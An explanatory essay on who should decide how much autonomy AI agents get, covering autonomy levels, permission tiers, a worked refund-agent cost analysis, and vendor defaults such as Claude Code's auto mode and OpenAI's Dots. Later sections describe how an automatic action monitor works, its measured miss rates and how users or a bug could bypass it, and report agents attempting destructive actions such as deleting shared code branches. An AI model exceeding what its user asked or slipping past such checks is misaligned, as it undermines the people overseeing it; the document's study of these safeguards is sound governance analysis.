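# Who should decide how much an AI agent may do on its own: deployers, vendors or regulators?

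## What is decided when an AI agent is given autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent connected to the shop's payment system can also refund the customer. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may do that alone or must first ask a person. That could be the organisation that uses the agent, the company that sells it, or the state.

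The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and shows that it continues among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI defines agents by their independence in accomplishing tasks on someone's behalf, and Anthropic by the language model directing its own process and choice of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. This plainer definition is enough for questions of permission, because permissions attach to tools.

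### The parties

The *vendor* is the company that builds or sells the model or the agent product. The model and the product often come from different companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the developer of the model from the platform it runs on, the suppliers of tools and the firm that assembles the finished system. The EU AI Act calls most of them "providers". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge.

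The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business. The Act's definition is similar but excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone whose agent books a family holiday is not a deployer under EU law. That person is a *user*, meaning whoever directs the agent and, if it is a personal agent, also sets its permissions. The roles can overlap, as when a retailer builds its own agent and is both vendor and deployer.

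*Regulator* here means any public body that makes or enforces rules binding the other parties. The AI Act has its own market surveillance authorities, but an agent that handles money or customers also falls under consumer and financial regulators, whose rules are much older than the technology.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A competent employee may still need a signature before spending the firm's money. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use that parallel to explain why their employer, ExxonMobil, gives some agents less autonomy than they could technically manage. Permission can also vary by place. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a robot whose good record in a warehouse does not justify the same freedom in a care home. The robot is equally capable in both buildings, but its permission in each depends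 on what somebody has decided about its use there.

Permission has two parts, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that an agent's tools and access rights allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all day without supervision, which gives it a lot of autonomy, but it can do very little. An agent with many tools that regularly stops to consult its user has a larger action-space but less autonomy. A shop can therefore restrict an agent by cutting it off from the payment system, or by keeping the connection and requiring an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow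 or refuse one action before it happens.

There may be no good grounds to let an agent act alone, even if it has the ability and access to do so. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines a trading agent that its owner has tested and cleared for ordinary markets. During a severe disruption, the model, strategy and credentials are unchanged, but the tests no longer apply because they depended on a certain volatility and liquidity. Any decision to let an agent act alone therefore has *conditions of use*: the tasks, tools, data and surroundings for which someone judged its autonomy acceptable. When those change, the decision needs review even if the agent has not changed.

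Some evidence suggests that what agents are allowed to do differs from what they can do. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median in early 2026 was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas growth driven by capability alone should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic concludes that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because running time is a rough proxy for autonomy and the mix of users was changing quickly over the same months.

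Capability and permission are not fully separate, because nobody should authorise an agent to do alone what it cannot do reliably. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, but the test they propose measures capability. The agent first attempts a task with no help, then gets more help from a user each round until it passes, which shows how much help it needs. By using the word "designed", they also treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, with almost no argument. This matters more for the question of who decides, because the deployer makes much of that choice when a product has adjustable settings.

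### Five levels and one task

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five autonomy levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the agent's tools and the user's request the same at every level. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user, who asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

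When the user is an **operator**, the user runs the project and the agent helps on demand. For example, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report the user has read when asked, and offers to complete the code when the user starts plotting data. It doesn't carry out its own suggestions without approval.

A **collaborator** shares the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the tasks. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

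When the user is a **consultant**, the agent plans and does most of the research itself. It asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them. A user who wants the quantitative work left until later has to tell the agent, which then revises the plan. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may not be able to take control of it directly.

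A user acting as an **approver** hears from the agent much less. Before the work starts, the user can list the events that need permission, such as any login screen. The agent then shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own datasets, and stops only when something blocks it, for example an analysis tool that needs an access key. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm the format it has picked.

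At the last level, the user is an **observer**. The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user's only means of oversight are the agent's activity log and an emergency off-switch.

People lose the most influence when they move from consultant to approver, because they stop contributing knowledge and only answer yes or no to a choice the agent has already made. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will accept requests without checking them. The observer level is stricter than most businesses would want, since it doesn't let people correct even a single action. IMDA's adaptation, which reduces the five levels to four, is looser and easier to use, since the agent at the top level needs no approval but people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA also makes the approver level more concrete with the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above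 a predefined amount.

A single autonomy level is too coarse for a whole agent, because the same agent can have different levels for different kinds of action and settings. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, uses one agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles about 60 per cent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. Dayos sorted the requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Each group is a *permission tier*, a set of actions that share one rule. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a similar worked example,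 in which a team lets its agent update routine software components alone but requires an approved plan before any change to the code that handles logins.

### Granting autonomy and taking it back

An *autonomy grant* is a decision that an agent may take a given kind of action, in a given setting, without a human approving it first. *Promotion* moves an agent to a higher autonomy level or a looser permission tier, and *demotion* moves it back.

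Shajari formalizes this idea by writing A ⪯ B when the set of permissions A is no more permissive than B in any respect, such as amount, type of action or data. B then allows every request that A allows. A promotion replaces A with a B that allows all the old requests and some new ones. Many real changes are neither promotions nor demotions. If a shop raises an agent's refund limit from $200 to $300 but restricts refunds to store credit, it widens one permission and narrows another, and nobody can rank the two settings without deciding which permission matters more.

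Several proposals deliberately make it harder to raise an agent's autonomy than to lower it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill. The agent gains autonomy in a skill only when the record of human corrections is good enough and a named step of human authorisation is on file, but loses it automatically when quality falls. Under *HAIF* (2026), a scheme for teams of people and AI, any team member can trigger a reduction in autonomy without formal approval.

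Promoting an agent also changes how people supervise it. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a person begins by reviewing every draft, later approves outputs before they take effect, and finally steps in only for exceptions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, adds a stage at which the agent acts first and people review the result later. At the top tier of *HAIF*, people only watch the boundaries and audit occasionally.

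Users of Claude Code move in the same direction without any formal scheme. By default, the product requires approval for each action. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to around 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That may well be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

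The practical difference between approving an agent's actions and auditing them is when a person can catch an error. An approver who spots a bad proposal loses a minute, but an auditor who spots it two weeks later has to undo the action, which is not always possible. Dayos audits its password resets and other automated requests every two weeks, which is tolerable because all of them are reversible.

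### The refund agent

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. A retailer buys a refund agent from a vendor. The agent reads a customer's message, finds the order, compares it with the returns policy and drafts a refund with a short reason. A clerk, who is the user, approves or corrects each draft before any money moves. After some months in which the clerk has corrected very little, the retailer allows the agent to issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. Larger refunds still go to the clerk, and a supervisor checks a sample of the small ones each week.

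The retailer has changed one setting but not the model or its tools. The clerk is still an approver for a $300 refund but is now something like an observer for a $50 refund, except that the shop can still step in and correct a single case.

The vendor and a regulator can also limit what the retailer's agent pays out. Suppose the vendor has built the product so that no customer can let it pay out more than $500 without a person's approval. That is a *ceiling*, a limit that the party below it cannot raise. A $350 refund is under the vendor's ceiling but over the retailer's limit, so it goes to the clerk. If the vendor cut its ceiling to $150, a $180 refund would also go to the clerk, even if the retailer wanted the agent to pay it alone. If a regulator required human approval for every automated payment above $100, any payment over that sum would need approval, whatever the retailer and vendor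 allowed. The agent may pay alone only up to the lowest of the three limits.

When limits are of different kinds, no single one is the tightest overall, so the agent may act alone only if every limit allows the action. For example, if the vendor blocked refunds to any card other than the one that paid, a $50 refund to a different card would fail even though it is below every limit on amount.

People and agents should also limit the authority they delegate. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent greater permissions than they hold themselves, so a clerk who can approve payments of up to $100 should not authorise the agent to pay $200. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the principle to agents that delegate to other agents. If the refund agent hands a payment to a payments agent, it should pass on only the access the payment needs.

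Existing law also applies to the refund. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, includes a refund agent among its examples. A retailer must respect customers' statutory rights, for instance when goods are faulty or a buyer changes their mind within the time allowed, and must honour its own contract terms, such as an extended returns period. It is responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The guidance calls for regular review by someone with appropriate experience but sets no limit on refund amounts.

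These duties mainly constrain refusals. A British customer entitled to $350 back for faulty goods must get it, and the $200 limit determines only whether a clerk has to be involved. Letting the agent refuse refunds on its own is a separate grant of autonomy, which a retailer that thinks only in sums of money could make without noticing. The customer bears the loss from a wrongful refusal, while the shop loses nothing that day.

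Someone must decide at least three things about the refund agent: how much it may refund on its own, whether it may refuse a refund on its own, and how far the retailer may loosen either rule. The vendor can learn from failures across many customers, but it may see little of any one business. Anthropic, for example, reports that it has limited visibility into how its customers build their agents. The retailer knows its orders and its fraud, but it also saves on clerks' wages each time it lets the agent do more. A regulator can represent shoppers who had no part in the choice, but it knows much less about the shop. It remains to be settled which of them should set each limit, and whose limits the others should be unable to raise.

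## How do deployers set and raise their own agents' permissions?

The retailer in the refund example decided on its own that its agent could pay up to $200. Some large organisations have written procedures for decisions like this, and several published theirs in 2026.

### ExxonMobil's two steps

At ExxonMobil, reviewers first rate what an agent can do, then decide how much of it the agent may do. The company added these steps to its two-year-old review process for AI projects, which already included risk questionnaires and trained advisers. According to Zheng and colleagues, capability ratings run from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy levels from A1 to A5. The capability rating caps the autonomy level, so an agent rated C3 can get A3 at most.

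| Rating | What the agent can do | Highest level | What people do at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | A1 | Start each task and correct the result |
| C2 | Reason well enough to advise | A2 | Decide and act, using the agent's advice |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | A3 | Supervise the agent's actions |
| C4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions |
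| C5 | Run a whole operation and adapt as it changes | A5 | Set policy in advance |

Reviewers then ask whether the risk at the capped level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again. A project that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

The step from A3 to A4 matters most in practice. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it, or another safeguard that limits the damage. At A4, nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones, so safety depends on how well people set the goal and the limits beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

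One of their two cases is an agent that repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. At a user's request, one component finds the missing data, another reads the system logs to work out the cause, and a third runs a job that fills the gap. Each component alone rates C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the components break a goal into steps and carry them out.

ExxonMobil could therefore have allowed A4, but it chose A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. A supervisor approves the consequential repairs and can reverse them. The company was comfortable with A3 because people can check the agent's results against an independent record, each component works in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Zheng and colleagues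 add that A2, where engineers would run every repair themselves, was also workable, so the procedure rules out some levels and leaves the company to choose among the rest.

The other case is an agent that helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 reports to review each year. It rates C3, but the company only lets it advise (A2). Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, and there is no independent record to check them against. Engineers also cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

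Almost everything in this procedure depends on what counts as acceptable risk. ExxonMobil decides this with its own questionnaires, and Zheng and colleagues invite other firms to use their own. They leave testing how consistently reviewers assign levels to later work. They tie a move from A2 to A3 to better tools for undoing mistakes and to growing confidence, but they don't specify how many successful repairs would justify it.

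The levels are also broad. A3 would cover the refund agent both before its promotion, when the clerk approves every refund, and after it, when the $200 limit and the weekly check could count as the safeguard for small refunds. A retailer that used ExxonMobil's levels would still need another way to decide when the clerk can stop approving small refunds.

### A state government, a bank and a technology agency

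Oklahoma state government's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* has bound all the state's agencies since 30 July 2026. It sets rules for the agents they deploy, assigning each a level from 0 to 5, and higher levels require more people to sign. An agency's business owner can approve an agent that only searches or recommends. From level 3, where an agent acts without approval of each step, the agency's executive leadership and the state's chief information officer must sign as well. The chief information officer also sets the level, so a supplier cannot classify its own product.

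From level 3 up, the agency must analyse how an attacker could misuse the agent, enter the agent in a state register and monitor it continuously with automatic alerts. If the monitoring stops, the agency must suspend the agent. A change of model, vendor, tools or data needs a new review before it takes effect.

At every level, a person must approve some actions, including payments, changes to official records and anything that affects who gets a benefit. So an Oklahoma agency could not do what the retailer did, however good its agent's record.

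OCBC, a Singapore bank whose case IMDA describes, sets similarly strict limits on its agents. Agents at its private bank read tax submissions, property documents and company reports, and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them. They make no decisions about credit or about accepting a client, and staff check the work partway through and at the end.

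GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its coding agents more autonomy by widening where people could use them. In October 2025 it offered them only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems, with no connection to outside tools. During that phase it built central logging and tested its defences against attack. It then began to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and to allow connections to approved tools. Staff had found the constant approval prompts tiring, so GovTech also let them run agents in an isolated environment where some commands need no approval.

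### How good must the record be?

None of these organisations publishes a number that would settle a promotion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which describes the network-repair agents at Microsoft Azure, at least names what to measure:

- the share of incidents that the agent resolves correctly without help
- the average time it takes to resolve one
- the share of its actions that were wrong or unnecessary
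- how often the system has to undo its work
- how often people override it

An agent moves up only if it meets the threshold on all five for a minimum period. Demotion is faster, and an agent automatically loses autonomy for a single category of incident if failures in that category pass a threshold. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to making suggestions. The paper gives no values for these thresholds.

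Weber and Taneja set numerical conditions for raising an agent's permissions. They divide the agent's outputs into batches and measure the share of each batch that a person had to correct. This share must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the firm has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass that, and a person must then authorise the change.

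The formula fails for a very good agent. If a clerk corrects nothing in any batch, ρ stays at zero and cannot fall, so the agent never qualifies. A firm could fix this by dropping the second condition once ρ is low enough, but it would have to choose the limit itself because Weber and Taneja suggest no value. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers and did not test the promotion rule.

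The retailer can work out a limit from its own costs. Suppose the clerk has checked 600 of the agent's drafts and found no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 600 correct drafts in a row would be (1 − p)^600, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. Statisticians call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of 600 correct drafts in a row would be less than 5 per cent.

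The shop makes 10,000 refunds a month that are small enough to qualify, and they average $80. At the upper bound, 50 would be wrong, which would cost the shop $4,000 if it lost the full amount each time. Having the clerk review every refund costs $1 each, or $10,000 a month. On these figures, the promotion saves at least $6,000 a month, minus the cost of the supervisor's weekly check.

The break-even error rate is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake, $1/$80, or 1.25 per cent. About 240 drafts without an error would bring the upper bound on the agent's error rate down to that level. With 600 drafts, promotion is still justified after two errors, which put the bound at about 1.05 per cent, but not after three, which put it at about 1.29 per cent.

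The right limit depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. Azure's agents carry out unnecessary repairs in up to 5 per cent of cases, four times the shop's break-even rate. Azure can tolerate this because its system checks each repair and automatically undoes the ones that go wrong, whereas a shop can't easily take back money it has paid to a customer.

All of this assumes the clerk was paying attention. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out which. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends occasionally having experts do the agent's task by hand and comparing the results. The worry is realistic, since people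 caught only 13.6 per cent of an agent's dangerous commands in a test that the software blog Hyrax describes.

Suppose the supervisor slips 20 wrong drafts into the clerk's queue and the clerk catches 12, or 60 per cent. At that catch rate, the upper bound on the agent's error rate rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 per cent, or 83 wrong refunds a month. The clerk would miss about 33 of those anyway, so promotion adds only 50 and still costs less than keeping this clerk's reviews. But the test also shows that the reviews work badly, and the shop may do better to improve them than to drop them.

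### Where the sum fails

The 600 drafts are evidence about only one model. If the vendor replaces it, the retailer has to know about the change and start counting again, which is why Oklahoma requires a new review and IMDA suggests that a model update may need a full one. Repeating the check is cheap for a busy shop. At 10,000 refunds a month, the clerk could check 600 new drafts in about two days, for $600, although two days in March are a poor sample of the returns after Christmas.

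Customers' behaviour can change as well. After the promotion, when a clerk no longer reads every draft, people can try different false stories until one works and then share it. If 2 per cent of the refunds were fraudulent, the shop would lose $16,000 a month, more than the reviews cost. The upper bound doesn't account for this, because it assumes that future requests will resemble the 600 that the clerk saw.

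The retailer should therefore decide what would trigger a demotion before it promotes the agent. For example, the supervisor could check 200 random refunds a week and require the clerk's approval again if four or more are wrong. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, this rule would give a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks. At 5 per cent, it would almost certainly trigger in the first week. But at the break-even rate of 1.25 per cent, it would trigger in only about one week in four, so a moderate decline could go undetected for a month or more.

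Rare, large losses are harder to foresee. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds might make the agent pay the same customers repeatedly, costing $50,000 before anyone stops it. There is about a 94 per cent chance that the fault wouldn't appear in 600 drafts. Yet the shop should expect it about once a month, and a single occurrence would cancel eight months of savings. The $200 limit doesn't help, because each payment is small. The shop needs a limit on the agent's total daily payments.

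The sum also leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, since their losses cost the shop nothing.

### What users do when they set the permissions themselves

Many people who work with agents set the permissions themselves. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with 750 sessions used full automatic approval about twice as often as newer users, and experienced users also interrupted the agent more.

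The extra interruptions may be evidence that experienced users are still watching, but they are much weaker evidence that these users make good choices about when to let the agent act alone.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action until the user changed the setting, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later found the option. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it long before that.

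An interruption is also a poor sign that somebody caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32 per cent, was that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

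Anthropic's figures for its own staff look better. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That fits the idea that people can safely supervise an agent less as it improves. However, Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, and an AI company's staff know its product unusually well.

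A test of users' judgement would have to compare the mistakes that got through in automatic and supervised sessions on tasks of similar risk. It would also need to cover fields other than software, because people can check code by running it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. With refunds, the clerk may also never learn of an overpayment, because the customer has little reason to complain.

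### Should deployers decide?

Deployers know things about their own systems that an outsider would not think to ask about. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent meant only to draft replies and route cases. In some ticketing systems, certain replies or routing steps close a case automatically, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases and some people don't get the help they need. A vendor could test the agent thoroughly and still miss this, because the problem comes from how the office has set up its software. Someone who works there could block the closing step before the agent starts.

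The deployer also issues the passwords and connections that the agent uses, and can withdraw them at once. IMDA advises firms to block a forbidden tool in the system itself, because an agent might not follow a written instruction to avoid it. A deployer can block a tool without waiting for a product update or a change in the law.

Anthropic warns that a legal duty to approve every action an agent takes would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather have rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Anthropic profits when people use its agents more, but the evidence about inattentive reviewers supports the same conclusion. The argument is weaker against narrower rules, such as Oklahoma's requirement that a person approve every payment.

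The main problem with leaving the decision to deployers is that they benefit from raising their agents' permissions. They see the savings every month but may not see the mistakes. IMDA's account of Dayos, the automation company with three tiers of IT requests, reports that its agent cut licence costs by $121,000 a year but gives no error rate. Heavy workloads can also give an agent more autonomy than anyone approved, without a change in its settings. The Canadian guide warns that overworked staff may start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions.

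Nobody outside the firm has to check the decision, either. ExxonMobil's reviewers and the supervisor who samples the shop's refunds all work for the firms they check. Oklahoma does better by having its chief information officer classify agents that other parts of the government want to use. But the agency using an agent is solely accountable for what it does, so the official who approves the agent does not answer for the result. A private firm could have a separate risk department classify its agents, although that department and the one using the agent would still report to the same management.

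Local knowledge is also less useful without the expertise to apply it. ExxonMobil has trained advisers, and Oklahoma's contracts can require a supplier to document its tests and the agent's known failures. A small shop has neither the staff nor the bargaining power. If it makes 100 refunds a month, it needs six months to collect 600 drafts, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then. Dropping the reviews would save it only $100 a month, too little to pay for a careful assessment. A shop like this will probably keep the product's default setting.

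## How do vendors set defaults, and do these work better than users' approvals?

A *default* is the permission setting that applies until someone changes it. If a small shop never opens the settings page, the vendor has in effect decided what the shop's agent may do on its own.

Vendors can also limit an agent by building in a ceiling, like the $500 limit in the refund example, or by making the product refuse certain actions whoever asks. They can give a customer's administrators settings that bind the rest of the staff. They can forbid some uses in their terms, but a contract clause doesn't stop an agent from acting and matters mostly afterwards, when the parties argue about who pays. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Dots combine these methods differently.

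### Claude Code drops the approval prompt

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode* for Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the approval prompts that were then the default. It began as a preview and opened to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had pinned a different default. Enterprise customers, and customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, still had to opt in. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it wanted to give these customers' administrators time to review the change.

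The exception didn't last long. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their own default changed. A month later, Ganglani (2026) reported in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. Administrators can still set a different default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

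The product has six modes in all. These four differ most in how much they leave to the agent:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What Anthropic suggests it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the working folder and takes a few other harmless actions | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
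| Auto | Everything, subject to the automatic check | Long tasks |
| Bypass | Everything, with almost no checks | Isolated machines only |

The automatic check compares a proposed action with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems other than the user's. It doesn't cover reading files or editing them inside the project, since a developer can review and reverse those edits later.

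Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent finds branches on the shared server and starts to delete them. The check would block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts.

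Users can get around most of these limits. In auto mode, the check never approves sending code or passwords to outsiders, but a user can switch modes or run the command by hand. Claude Code asks before deleting critical folders in every mode, but users in bypass mode can turn off that prompt. The customer's own prohibitions are firmer, because a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode. The one exception is the tool that lets Claude end a conversation, which a customer can't block as long as Claude has at least one other tool.

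An administrator's control also depends on the vendor's software working. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that let sessions already in auto mode stay in it after an administrator had disabled the mode.

### Dots keep the prompt for purchases

OpenAI announced its personal agents, Dots, in late September 2026. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own computer, works through the apps its user connects, and keeps working between conversations.

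The user decides what a dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two layers of control over a dot's actions: Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before the dot acts. So, as in Claude Code, the vendor doesn't rely only on users to write good rules.

Purchases follow a separate procedure. In November OpenAI added a digital wallet for American subscribers to its Pro plan. The wallet gives the AI agent, called a Dot, a payment token instead of the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

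OpenAI kept requiring a person to approve purchases while Anthropic was removing most approval prompts from coding. These decisions are compatible because the two kinds of approval differ. A coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day, often for commands that take some expertise to read. A shopper gets far fewer prompts, and a list of items and a price is easy to understand. However, the fingerprint proves only who approved the purchase, and the buyer may not have read the list.

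Organisations get Dots by default as well. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that administrators of Enterprise workspaces could try them in a preview until 18 November 2026, after which Dots became available unless the administrator opted out. Anthropic uses the same method for some new features. Its *Release notes* say that a new version of projects, in which users hand Claude a stream of related work, starts turning on for eligible Team customers on 9 December unless an owner keeps it disabled. In both cases, an administrator who misses the notice gets the feature without having chosen it.

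### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's main argument for replacing the prompts is that people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of prompts by the company's count in March 2026, and 97 per cent by its count in August.

Users may approve most actions because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users of the same product reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, which is better evidence of how they review its work. Part of the gap between the rejection rates for plans and actions must come from taste, since people reject plans they merely dislike. Still, the gap suggests that users do push back when they are asked about the work as a whole and can follow it.

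Many users had also stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on. The new default therefore lets the agent do more on its own for users who had approved every command, but tends to restrict it for users who had a blanket rule.

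Research on older software supports the idea that people tire of warnings. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a consultancy's guide, cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2 per cent of warnings about insecure connections. It also cites a 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology* that found attention fading after two or three exposures. These studies are independent of any agent vendor, but a browser warning appears when people try to visit a page they have chosen, while an agent's prompt may concern an action they never thought of. The studies also don't measure how many dangerous actions a user would let an agent take.

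### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure directly whether users approve dangerous commands. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

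Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6 per cent, the figure that Hyrax quotes. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the results:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
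| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With these testers, using both safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the 89.0 per cent that the check would have stopped alone. If people had been as likely to catch the commands the check missed as any others, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it allowed. They caught 6, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

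The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five in every six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, or not have cared. If a vendor only reduced the number of prompts, users would probably still approve most dangerous commands.

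The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is far too wide to be chance, but it's unclear whether it would be as wide in ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that nothing there can do any damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that performed better. It also reported the testers' results only for clearly dangerous commands, although many real mistakes are ambiguous.

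A catch rate should also be read alongside the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. When Anthropic ran the automatic check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions in March, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

The same March tests included a harder set of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in employees' sessions. The check missed about nine of them (17 per cent), but with so small a sample the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

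Some of those 52 cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, which shows that people paying attention to their own work do catch some of these actions. Anthropic fairly concluded at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had switched off all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

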